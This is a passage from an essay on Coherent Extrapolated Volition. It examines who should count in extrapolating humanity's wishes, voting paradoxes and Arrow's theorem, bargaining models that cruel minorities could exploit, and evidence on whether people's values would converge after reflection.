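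Arbital adds that caring about animals does not require extrapolating their wishes. Extrapolated animals might want to become emperors who rule over other, suffering animals, and there are enough of them to outvote us. People who care about animals can still use their own influence to protect them. According to Arbital, it is fair that this uses up some of their influence, since other people may not share their concern.

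These arguments could also justify leaving out everyone except the people who built the machine. If we can trust humans to include chimpanzees when that is right, we could trust the builders to include the rest of us. Arbital recognises the problem and gives a mainly political answer. Living people can withdraw their support from the project or fight over it, and chimpanzees can't. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary that people might settle on because each expects the others to accept it. It excludes the dead, who, Arbital notes, can't object.

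Infants and tribes who have never heard of AI will not complain if their wishes are left out. Arbital includes them partly because their relatives might object, and partly because they will have to live in the future that the machine creates. The second reason is much better, but it also applies to chimpanzees and to people not yet born.

If infants are included, it is still unclear what the machine should do with their wishes, which might lead them away from becoming human adults. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside that range to grow into it before choosing its own course. A six-year-old, for instance, would first have to reach eighteen. Leaving children out would be simpler, but Baum points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15.

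Future people pose a larger problem. Baum worries that if the machine follows only the wishes of people alive now, it may use up resources that later generations need, because people tend to care less about the distant future. But if the machine counts future people equally, their wishes may determine the whole outcome. The 10²⁰ people who could one day live in our galaxy would outnumber the eight billion now alive by more than ten billion to one.

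We also don't know which future people to count, because who will exist depends on the plan. A plan to fill the galaxy with football supporters would create 10²⁰ people who would vote for it. Baum notices the same difficulty with posthumans, people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer human. Most living people might prefer to stay as they are, so whether posthumans ever exist could depend on whether the machine counts posthumans' wishes before there are any.

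A commenter on Arbital doubts that "everyone alive, equally" is such an obvious boundary. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to include future generations. If the aim is to prevent a fight over the machine, the natural approach is to give everyone enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. This seems to me a serious problem for the political argument for equal weights, though not for someone who favours them because they are fair.

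### Making copies

Digital minds could make equal weights very easy to abuse. Baum cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's observation that an AI can be copied in large numbers, and the same would be true of a person whose mind ran on a computer. Suppose such a person made 72 billion copies of himself just before the machine extrapolated everybody. He and his copies would then have slightly more than 90% of the votes among 80 billion minds.

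A person could, without intending any harm, dominate the vote by copying himself. A scientist who had never heard of CEV might split into a trillion copies to test a trillion hypotheses, planning to merge them again that evening. If the machine counted people before the merge, the scientist would have over 99% of the votes.

If someone made many copies of himself, the designers could make all the copies share one vote. That seems right on the day he makes them, but after fifty years apart they might have different careers, friends and opinions, and it would be odd to still treat them as one person. The designers could instead count only people who were alive on some earlier date, which would stop anyone from gaining votes by copying but would exclude every child born since. Or they could assign votes to kinds of possible mind rather than to individuals, so that a crowd of near-identical people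 counted for little more than one of them. They would then have to decide how similar two minds must be to count as the same kind, and a large population whose members happened to think alike would lose most of its votes.

Baum says that denying AIs the vote because they would outvote humans resembles apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority disenfranchised the black majority. But if AIs get the vote, they may control the result. Yampolskiy would avoid this dilemma by never building machines that deserve a say. Baum replies that these might be the most capable machines, so we could lose many of the benefits of AI by not building them.

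People can also change the electorate without digital minds. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of Baum's later work there, mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to do this. A rule that counts whoever is alive on a certain day gives people a motive for both.

### How the machine measures their views

Extrapolating wishes is a way of measuring them, and the method can matter a great deal. As an example, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains against present ones, which found discount rates from −6% to infinity. If we treat these as yearly rates, the lowest makes a benefit a hundred years away count for nearly 500 times as much as the same benefit today, and the highest makes it count for nothing. Some of this spread arises because the studies asked about different things,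 such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from the methods. In a decision about a galaxy that nobody can reach for billions of years, such differences would outweigh everything else.

CEV is supposed to remove such inconsistencies by improving people's judgement, but Baum doubts that the resulting views would always be better. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children and that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar did not want this before he took up philosophy. One philosopher is weak evidence, and Baum accepts that nobody knows how typical such cases are. He also questions Yudkowsky's hope that people would become nicer by growing up together, because groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and because much of the best moral philosophy came from people working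 largely alone.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose the machine has a list of people and an accurate account of what each wants. Amir, Beth and Carlos have to choose between filling the galaxy with cities, leaving it as wilderness, and using its stars to generate energy. Amir prefers cities, then wilderness, then energy. Beth prefers wilderness, then energy, then cities. Carlos prefers energy, then cities, then wilderness.

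Two of the three prefer cities to wilderness, two prefer wilderness to energy, and two prefer energy to cities. The group's preferences are therefore circular, although each person's are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. If the machine holds a vote between two of the options and then a vote between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides what happens to the galaxy.

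In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that limits what any voting rule based on rankings can do. Its usual modern form applies to a finite group of at least two people choosing among at least three options, and concerns whether a rule can meet four conditions.

1. Whatever rankings people have, the rule produces a complete group ranking with no cycles.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
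3. The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two, and not on what they think of any others.
4. Nobody is a dictator, someone whose preferences the group always follows whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four.

CEV partly avoids the theorem because it does not promise a complete ranking. The machine acts only where people's wishes cohere, and otherwise it leaves the matter alone. Suppose it prefers one option to another only if more than two thirds of people do. Amir, Beth and Carlos then reach no decision, and no group can get into a cycle over three options. But the required majority rises with the number of options. In a cycle of *m* options, each person can agree with at most *m* − 1 of the *m* steps, so to rule out every cycle the machine must require a majority of more than

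(*m* − 1)/*m*.

With ten options, this safeguard requires over 90% agreement, and with a thousand, over 99.9%. A galaxy could be used in far more than a thousand ways, so a machine that relied on the safeguard would need close to unanimity. It would seldom act, and meanwhile the expansion of space would keep carrying galaxies out of reach.

### Comparing how much people care

Yudkowsky's rule for coherence also takes into account how strongly people feel. Rankings leave this information out, and it can break a cycle. In this invented example, each person scores their favourite option 100 and their least favourite 0.

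| | Cities | Wilderness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Beth | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Carlos | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 160 | 150 |
| Total if we double Carlos's scores | 120 | 160 | 250 |

Wilderness wins on the original scores, but energy wins if we double Carlos's. Doubling them would not change any choice Carlos makes, even between gambles, because it keeps his options in the same order and proportions. So we cannot learn from his choices which row of totals to use. We would have to know whether the difference between his best and worst outcomes matters more to him than Amir's does to Amir.

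Without such comparisons, Arrow's problem returns. Suppose the group's ranking of cities and wilderness can depend only on people's scores for those two options, and must stay the same whichever units we choose for each person. We can then rescale everyone's scores so that the option they prefer gets 1 and the other gets 0. This removes all information about the strength of their preferences and leaves only which option each person prefers, which is the information Arrow's theorem starts from.

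Scoring everyone's wishes from 0 to 100 is a simple way to compare them, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Carlos might barely care about distant galaxies, while Amir has devoted his life to them. A superintelligence that understood both brains might make a better comparison, but somebody would still have to decide which feature of a brain measures how much a person cares.

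Some people also refuse to trade certain values for anything. In Baum's example, one person holds that nobody may ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. The machine cannot add up these views if it treats both as infinitely strong, but limiting their strength would misrepresent what both people believe.

### A parliament of volitions

Arbital suggests combining people's wishes through Bostrom's parliamentary model, which the last section applied to different versions of Nadia. Bostrom devised it for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. In Arbital's adaptation, the delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes.

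Bargaining lets a minority win on the issues it cares about most. Suppose 100 delegates each have 100 points to spend on various decisions. The five who represent vegans spend all their points, 500 in total, on protecting animals. The other 95 have little to gain from hurting animals once a superintelligence can provide for them, so they spend only 2 points each, 190 in total, on keeping the right to do so. The vegans win that decision, and the others use their remaining points to decide what to do with the galaxies. Nobody has to compare how strongly the two groups feel, because every delegate has the same number of points.

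Under majority rule, 51 delegates in the parliament could ignore the other 49. To prevent this, Bostrom's model has the delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle each vote, with an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The lottery never takes place, but because the delegates act as though it might, even a small minority has something to offer. If the bargaining fails altogether, the expected result is a "random dictator", a single delegate drawn by lot who decides everything.

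In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining moral theories, as when one person is torn between them, from combining the views of different people. The distinction matters for coherent extrapolated volition because people, unlike theories, can suffer when they are outvoted, and some people may want others to suffer.

### How cruelty gains bargaining power

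In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital's entry on CEV accepting an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves. They are not bluffing to get a better deal, because hell for the others is what they really want. Suppose also that, for the other 99%, heaven is worth 1, nothing at all is worth 0, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the bargaining fails, a random dictator gives the 99% an expected value of

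0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would be better off letting the 1% have the entire future, as long as the 1% agreed not to create hell.

The result depends on how many people want hell and on how bad it would be.

| Share who want hell | How bad hell is, if heaven is worth 1 | Value of the lottery to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.999 |
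| 1% | 10 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 |
| 1% | 1,000 | −9.01 |

If value is proportional to resources, the majority in the second row would give up as much as 11% of the future to avoid the lottery. The majority in the last row would accept a guaranteed punishment nine times as bad as heaven is good. So the more cruelty people want, the more the parliament will offer them not to inflict it.

The 1% might not get everything they could demand. The lottery gives them only a 1% chance of their hell, so they gain from a deal too, and the majority could hold out for better terms. One can also argue that hardly anyone would still want to torture others after long reflection, which depends on how far people's wishes converge. The first row shows that very small numbers of fanatics do little damage if hell is only 100 times as bad as heaven is good. But a superintelligence could presumably devise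 something much worse than that. Milder malice also gives people bargaining power, since someone who would quite like to see the neighbours humiliated can demand something in return for giving that up, while a kinder person has no such wish to trade.

Yudkowsky agreed that this flaw was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such flaws, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

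### Other starting points for the bargain

The delegates could instead bargain from what would happen if the machine did nothing. The 1% could then refuse to agree but could not threaten anyone with hell. But anybody whose agreement the others need could hold out for a large share. Doing nothing is also worse for some people than for others. Someone dying of cancer needs the machine urgently and would accept poor terms, while a healthy billionaire could wait.

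Alternatively, each person could start with an equal share of what the machine can reach, and be forbidden to use it to harm the other owners. If the machine can reach 20 billion galaxies, as Ord estimates, each of eight billion people would get two and a half. But a cruel owner could still fill those galaxies with new people and torture them. To prevent that, the designers would have to protect people who do not exist when the bargaining begins, so they would still have to decide who has standing.

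Equal shares seem the best of these starting points for preventing extortion. But they also build in a good deal of the morality that Yudkowsky wanted to leave to humanity, including who owns the galaxies and what counts as harm.

### What a majority could do

Preventing minorities from extorting concessions does not protect them from the majority. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considers what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to be nice after extrapolation. The selfish 80% might let people create and torture innocent beings, since the voters themselves would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%, or to make sure that they grew up to be selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

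The 20% would object strongly, and under his rules for coherence their objection might stop the majority. But he had already decided that those rules might not apply when the machine chooses its own successor, which is when a majority could do the most harm. According to Arbital, the parliament might not always help either, because a majority might enjoy absolute power so much that it would outbid even a very determined minority.

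A reader found these possibilities very uncomfortable but could not say why. Yudkowsky suggested that the reader believed in inalienable rights, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and disliked seeing CEV put them to a vote. But the machine could learn about such rights only from people who believe in them, and Yudkowsky asked whether the reader would want to live under a small minority's idea of an inalienable right that the reader did not share. He guessed that humanity would give the machine's successor a bill of rights, but he refused to write one into the initial dynamic because he said he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He offered the Last Judge and the programmers' freedom to switch the machine off as safeguards.

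The same reader would have preferred a machine that followed each person's volition separately, with no power to impose anything on anyone. Yudkowsky objected mainly that this choice could never be undone. A collective procedure can become an individual one if people would want that, but the reverse is impossible because under an individual procedure no one's volition has authority over the rules that govern how people affect one another. Any mistake the programmers made in those rules would therefore be permanent. People could still agree to pool their decisions, but they could not bind anyone who refused, or an infant whose own wishes led to a terrible outcome.

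Yudkowsky is right that a collective procedure can become an individual one, and this is a good argument for keeping options open. But only the majority could make that change. If 80% of people wanted to disenfranchise the other 20%, they would have no reason to switch to a procedure that protected the minority. The possibility of switching would therefore reassure the 20% only if they already trusted the majority.

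### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg traces the trouble to a more general feature of these proposals, which is that the machine adopts wishes about a particular person, say Steve, from billions of other people, while Steve has almost no influence over which wishes it adopts. Cederborg would require any such machine to give each person a meaningful say over the wishes that concern them. Under one version of this rule, the machine would ignore a wish about Steve unless the wish expressed concern for his well-being or he would approve of the machine considering it.

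In the earlier example, the machine would then disregard the wish to put everyone else in hell. If the 1% won the lottery and left the others with nothing, the lottery would be worth 0.99 to the 99%, and the threat would be gone. The rule protects everyone in the same way.

Cederborg presents this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good proposal, and stating it precisely would take some work. For example, an inquisitor may sincerely believe that torturing Steve will save his soul, which sounds like concern for his well-being. If Steve is a murderer, he might not approve of other people's wish to lock him up. Somebody who wants the galaxy left as wilderness has no particular person in mind, but would still prevent Steve from living there.

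He also argues that no version of CEV can meet the condition, because the group decides which wishes to adopt. Whether CEV with this protection added would still be CEV is partly a question of naming. Yudkowsky would probably object to adding it, as he objected to a bill of rights, because the programmers would be making a moral choice on humanity's behalf. But his estimate that three in ten of the rights he wrote down would be mistaken is mainly a reason to write down very few, and a rule against torturing people to please their enemies should be among the correct ones.

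## Whether people would agree after reflection, and what is lost if they do not

If nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes were for roughly the same future, the designers could combine those wishes in almost any sensible way and get a good result. But even a perfectly fair rule for combining them would have to disappoint many people if they would disagree more as they learned and thought more.

### Reasons to expect agreement

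Yudkowsky lists several kinds of disagreement that extrapolation might remove. Some arise because people guess differently about facts, and would stop if they knew more. For example, two ministers who argue about whether a vaccine is dangerous may both want children to be healthy, so their dispute may end once they agree about the vaccine. Others arise because people settle for poor solutions to problems, and would find better ones if they thought faster. Still others come from impulses that would matter less if people were more like who they wish they were.

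He also argues that kind wishes add up while hatreds cancel out. In his examples of hostility, between Israelis and Palestinians and between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, each side's ill will cancels the other's. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other, which he compares to the light in a laser.

Suppose there are ten peoples of equal size, and each wants to ruin one of the others, with no two choosing the same victim. Each people's hatred has a weight of 10, and so does its wish to survive. Each plan to ruin a people then has 10 in favour and 10 against, so none succeeds. If every people also has a mild wish, with a weight of 2, to protect the Earth from asteroids, that wish has 20 in favour and nothing against.

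This works only because the hatreds have different targets. If nine of the peoples hate the tenth, their hatreds add up to 90, and the tenth must care nine times as much about its own survival just to balance them. Persecuted minorities have often been in this position. Kind wishes can also conflict, since someone who loves cities and someone who loves wilderness may wish each other well and still want different things for the same galaxy. The argument therefore gives fairly good reason to expect agreement about common dangers, but weak reason to expect agreement about what to build once those dangers are gone.

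People may also accept CEV because they expect everyone else to change. Yudkowsky imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless. They might instead tell him to extrapolate the whole world's volition, far enough for everybody to see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky would happily take this advice, though he hopes they don't discover that "we'll all end up as atheists". Both sides can support the same procedure while making incompatible predictions about its result. If both are wrong because people would go on disagreeing about religion for ever, both sides may feel cheated.

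### The case against convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the idea that rational people would reach the same beliefs and values under ideal conditions, including plenty of time and information, and freedom from bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced that axiom got a different but consistent geometry, which describes curved surfaces, and Leibo and colleagues think AI safety could similarly do without convergence.

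The blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes "mistake theory", according to which people disagree because somebody has made an error, from "conflict theory", according to which some disagreements come from different interests and ways of life, and no argument will remove them. Suppose four villagers are dividing a harvest. One wants equal shares, another wants to give most to the hungriest, a third wants to reward whoever worked hardest, and the last wants to serve the elders first. They could agree about every fact, including how hungry each person is, and still disagree about who should get what.

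Leibo and colleagues class CEV as mistake theory because it treats people's present inconsistencies as noise and gives more authority to what they would think after an idealised process. They point out that many actual disagreements survive education, information and time to think. In their view, societies hold together through courts, elections and habits of compromise, and trying to find one correct set of values may end in coercion. In an earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they argued that societies function despite internal "misalignment that cannot be argued away".

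This is a serious objection to using CEV as a plan for the entire future, because such a plan would need people to agree about a great deal. It is less damaging to the 2004 proposal, which needs people to agree about some important things but lets them go on disagreeing about the rest. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everybody to discover, and he accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent.

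The evidence of stubborn disagreement is also less decisive than it looks, because a university degree adds very little compared with the knowledge people would have under CEV, and nobody has ever thought about a question for a thousand years. But it is the only kind of evidence we have, and it gives us no particular reason to expect convergence, so people who rely on convergence still need to argue for it.

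Leibo and colleagues do not assume that people would come to agree even about facts, because standards of evidence differ between cultures, though they accept that better information can settle some disputes. Their doubt about facts is hard to apply to Fred, since the diamond is in box B whatever standard of evidence he uses. The more modest claim that people could agree about all the facts and still want different things is much easier to defend, and it is just as serious a problem for CEV.

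Values also differ between generations. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a challenge from the economist Robin Hanson, who asks why people who fear alien values in future AIs do not fear them in future humans. The genes we share with our descendants may not prevent such a difference, because people get many of their values from the culture they grow up in, and cultures now change noticeably within a lifetime.

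One could also reply that values change because people hear good arguments. To support this, we would have to find the arguments that changed people's minds about, say, sex before marriage, and show that they would have persuaded our great-great-grandparents. Some moral changes might pass this test. But contraception and city life, rather than arguments, probably caused much of the change in attitudes to sex before marriage.

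Whether reflection would eventually remove the effects of upbringing matters for CEV because the machine starts from the values of whoever is alive when somebody switches it on. If it would, a machine started in ancient Athens would produce the same result as one started today. If not, the future would depend on when the machine was started, and we would have no obvious reason to think our date was the right one.

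### What happens when people deliberate

Researchers have studied what happens when people deliberate for a short time, which only distantly resembles the reflection that CEV imagines. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They used an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. They built it from Chinchilla, a language model that newer ones had overtaken before the study came out, so the study is dated as a demonstration of AI but not as evidence about people.

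Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a short opinion in private. The machine mediator drafted statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned those likely to rank highest. The members ranked these and criticised the top one, and the mediator then revised it. Each question took about 15 minutes. When another participant also acted as a mediator, for a bonus, the groups preferred the machine's statement to that participant's 56% of the time.

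The researchers also measured whether people's own opinions moved closer together. They scored each group by taking the percentage of people on the larger side and subtracting the percentage on the smaller side, so a three-to-two split scored 20 points and a four-to-one split scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to roughly one person switching sides in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But people said their view had not changed at all in about 60% of discussions.

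In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups moved no closer together. This is some evidence against the idea that people agree more once they understand each other. The way people encountered each other's views mattered, at least over an hour or so. CEV's designers would also have to choose how people encounter each other's views when they decided what it means for people to have "grown up farther together".

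Different groups might converge on different answers, because each might simply move towards whichever side began with more members. To check this, the researchers held an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, in three weekly sessions. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
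|---|---|---|
| We should try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| The UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| The country should encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| The minimum wage should rise | 77% | 85% |
| The country should reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Opinions about Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare rose from 33% to 41%, but the rise could easily have been due to chance. Tessler and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory and the evidence for the last three shifts in the table marginal.

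People can also move in the same direction without agreeing more. If we count everyone who did not agree about asylum as disagreeing, the assembly began with a clear majority, 22 points ahead of the other side, and ended almost evenly split, with a gap of 2 points.

The experiment tests very little of what CEV proposes. The assembly left out the expert testimony that usually precedes such discussions, so its members hardly "knew more", and they had only a quarter of an hour to think. The researchers had also trained the mediator to find statements that people would endorse. They note that people may endorse a statement because it came from a fair process, without fully agreeing with it.

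In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that the system could generate, for example, 32 candidate statements and return the winner of a simulated election. In earlier tests, the researchers removed parts of the system and found that this election contributed most to the statements' popularity. So some of the common ground came from searching for wording that everyone could accept. That is useful in politics, but a machine about to act on the statement would need to check whether people agreed on more than the wording.

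*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Volpe reads Habermas as saying that a certain kind of consensus must exist before good discussion can begin, not that discussion should be designed to produce it.

The moral-graph study by Klingefjord and colleagues, also from 2024, comes closer to CEV because it asks people which values they would grow into. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should answer three divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

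The chatbot tried to get past slogans such as "pro-choice" by asking people what they had paid attention to in their own meaningful choices. One resulting value was to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another was to help her find people with more life experience. The researchers then showed participants pairs of values and asked which was wiser for that situation. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because it clarifies what was important about the other. Together, these judgements form a "moral graph", in which arrows point from each value to a wiser one.

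Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph fair even if it did not rank their own value as wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had told the system to treat them as experts.

These are encouraging results on a subject that usually divides Americans bitterly. But people can think a result is fair without agreeing with it, and it is easier to agree on how to talk to a frightened girl than on what abortion law should be. Someone who thinks abortion is murder might approve of the chatbot's kind answer and still want to ban abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method is not well suited to situations where one side can win only if the other loses.

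Moral philosophers have spent far longer on such questions than anyone in these experiments. They have heard one another's best arguments and still disagree about whether consequences are all that matters. This is some evidence that reflection alone does not produce agreement, but it is not conclusive, because philosophers have a professional incentive to disagree and a forty-year career may be too short to reach agreement.

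### Whether other people are as dangerous as a misaligned AI

If people's values would always differ slightly, even after reflection, the loss could be very large on Yudkowsky's own assumptions, as Carlsmith explains, even though we live with such differences now. If a small error in an AI's goal ruins the future under extreme optimisation, a small difference between two people's values might do the same, whether or not the optimiser is a machine.

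Some of Yudkowsky's friends do not share his objections to endlessly repeating the best experience or to pleasant illusions. If they still felt this way after reflection, their ideal future would be nearly worthless to him, and in that sense no better than one created by machines that make paperclips.

Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to the train lines through San Francisco. For much of the route, it doesn't matter which line you take because they all stop at the same stations, but towards the end they separate and take passengers to opposite sides of the map. Similarly, moral theories have similar implications for familiar cases like stealing from the poor, because people developed them to fit those cases, but they can have wildly different ones for what to do with a galaxy.

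To see how much you might lose in your neighbour's ideal future, suppose that a future's value to you is the product of several factors, such as how happy and free people are, whether their achievements are real, which creatures exist, and whether anyone suffers. For each factor, your neighbour's ideal future achieves some fraction of what yours would.

| Achieved on each factor | Value with 5 factors | Value with 10 factors | Value if we average the factors |
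|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 95% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 80% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 50% |

Someone who shaped the future and was 80% right about each of ten factors would lose almost nine tenths of the possible value if value is the product of those factors, but only a fifth if it is their average. Much therefore depends on which formula is closer to the truth, and people who have reflected might disagree about that as well.

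Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would make a future far better than paperclips, but he follows the suspicion to an absurd conclusion. If small differences in values ruin everything, you should not trust anyone else to shape the future, or even yourself next year, since by then you may have fallen in love or read a book that changed you slightly. The only safe dictator would be you at this exact moment. He wants to show that anyone who finds this absurd has to weaken one of the assumptions behind it or explain why humans are an exception.

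Carlsmith calls the obvious explanation, that humans would converge on reflection and AIs would not converge with us, a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Humans do have similar bodies, genes and upbringings. But he notes that people who predict misaligned AI often say its first goals will be a tangle, and the result will depend on exactly how it sorts them out. That seems true of people too. Many human wishes are also selfish or partial, and these can conflict even when they are alike, as when Bob wants the best for Bob and Sally wants the best for Sally.

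I think the defender has a better answer than claiming full convergence, which is that some differences are much smaller than others. In the table, someone who reaches 95% on each of ten factors still gives you 60% of the possible value, while a machine that reaches 50% on each gives you a thousandth. The same formula can therefore make most other people tolerable and most machines disastrous. However, the numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how far apart people's considered values are. If people reached only about 80% on each factor, this answer would offer little comfort, because you would get only about 11% of the possible value.

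Carlsmith suggests that the problem may be about power as much as values. Nobody knows what their neighbours would do with absolute control over the galaxies, and ordinary life is arranged so that nobody has that much power. He adds that dividing power does not by itself make an outcome good. Humans would still get nothing if several machines shared the future and each used its share to make a different kind of office supply.

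A commenter on the essay objects to the idea that we lose whenever powerful beings with other values join us. Each new person dilutes everyone else's share of power, yet the commenter doubts that we would be better off with 800 million people on Earth than with eight billion. This objection is a good one where people can trade and nobody is in charge, but it is less useful for CEV, which puts one machine in a position to decide for everyone.

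### Sharing a future without agreeing about it

People who want different things can sometimes all get what they want. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of two people who each want an apple, who will probably be in dispute only if there are too few apples for both. Sarma concludes that a goal suited to humanity requires an outcome that satisfies everyone, even if people never settle their disagreements. Whether such an outcome exists depends on how much the machine has to share out.

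With 20 billion galaxies to share out, groups with different values could gain a great deal from trade. Suppose one group wants as many happy people as possible and does not mind where they live. Another wants wilderness, and 90% of what it cares about lies in the nearest 1% of galaxies. If they divide every region equally, each gets half of what it wants. If the wilderness group instead takes the nearest 1% and gives up the rest, it gets 90% of what it wants, and the other group gets 99%.

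Forethought hopes that people can hit a narrow target by aiming at it. Trade makes this more plausible, because one group can get close to its own target without persuading anyone else to adopt it. In the example, nearly all the galaxies can be used to create happy lives even if only half of the people care about doing so.

The gains disappear if each group wants every galaxy used for its own ideal. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians who have split into two factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. If each faction thinks the other's pleasure is worthless, they can do no better than divide the galaxies, and each loses half the possible value, unless they can find a third kind of pleasure that both consider 90% as good as their own. But if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, a blend of the two ideals might be worth little to either faction.

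Some conflicts that look hopeless may be easier to resolve than this one. Carlsmith contrasts classical utilitarians, who would fill the universe with bliss, with negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering and would prefer an empty universe. But negative utilitarians do not object to bliss that involves no suffering, so both might accept a universe full of such lives if the machine could guarantee them. They would still disagree about how small the risk of suffering had to be, and that argument could be bitter with billions of galaxies at stake.

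Trade also depends on everyone keeping to the deal and on nobody gaining from threats. A badly designed bargain can reward the people with the cruellest wishes, as in the case of the 1% who wanted hell for everyone else.

### What to do if nothing coheres

CEV's defenders can reply that the machine would act only where people's wishes cohere, but people may agree on less than it seems. Leibo and colleagues point out that "prevent human extinction" sounds uncontroversial until somebody has to carry it out. People then have to decide what they would give up and which parts of human life they most need to preserve, and some cultures rank sacred values above survival. Nearly everyone can support an aim even when no plan for achieving it has a majority. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people want to prevent a deadly plague, but 40 of them want compulsory vaccination, 30 want closed borders and 25 want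 to shut down the laboratories that might release it.

A superintelligence might find a plan that all three groups prefer to their own, such as a harmless cure that people can take if they fall ill. Better options remove some disagreements, which gives a superintelligence an advantage over an ordinary government. They are less likely to remove a disagreement about what people should do with the next billion years.

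How much we lose by acting only where people would agree after reflection depends on what we wanted CEV to do. We may lose very little if we wanted it to provide emergency help. But if we wanted it to make the best possible use of everything in reach, we could lose most of it, because galaxies keep moving out of reach while the machine waits for agreement.

If a machine found no agreement about anything important, a defender could say that the designers must have extrapolated badly. Arbital says this about any method that finds people would not object to being turned into paperclips. But if defenders treat agreement as evidence that humanity has a coherent volition and always blame the method when it finds none, no result could count against their claim.

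Coherence alone does not show that an extrapolation method is good. A method that ignored people's actual values and assigned everyone the same wishes would also produce unanimous agreement.

Yudkowsky thinks it is legitimate, though dangerous, to try more than one plausible definition of what humanity "wants", provided that the search is small, looks only for coherence, and stops at a good enough result. He also thinks a Last Judge should check that the answer makes sense. In his example, the machine could adjust how far it extrapolates people and try carrying out the steps in two different orders. If neither order worked, it would have to give up, since "it looks like humankind doesn't want anything."

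The more methods a team tries, the more likely it is to find agreement by accident. Suppose that people have no common wish about distant galaxies, and that each method has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. If the methods' errors are independent, three methods have a 14% chance of producing at least one false agreement, and twenty have a 64% chance. A team that kept trying new methods until one found agreement would almost certainly get a false result eventually.

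The claim that humanity's wishes cohere is testable in principle, given a fixed list of methods and a rule for stopping, though nobody can run the test now. The designers would also have to accept failure if the wishes did not cohere. Yudkowsky considers further options for a team that rejects its first result, including extrapolating an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. These might cohere much better than we do, but the team would have chosen who was in the civilisation and could no longer claim to be asking what humanity wants.

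Arbital's reply about paperclips is reasonable within limits. If a thermometer reads 40 degrees in melting ice, we conclude that it is broken, because we know the temperature of melting ice from other sources. We know just as well that people don't want to be turned into paperclips, so a method that misses this is broken too. But we have no independent knowledge of what people would want done with a lifeless galaxy after a thousand years of thought. If the designers discarded every method that found disagreement on that question, the remaining methods would all find agreement, whether or not people would really agree.

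## Attempts to make the target precise, and proposals to replace it

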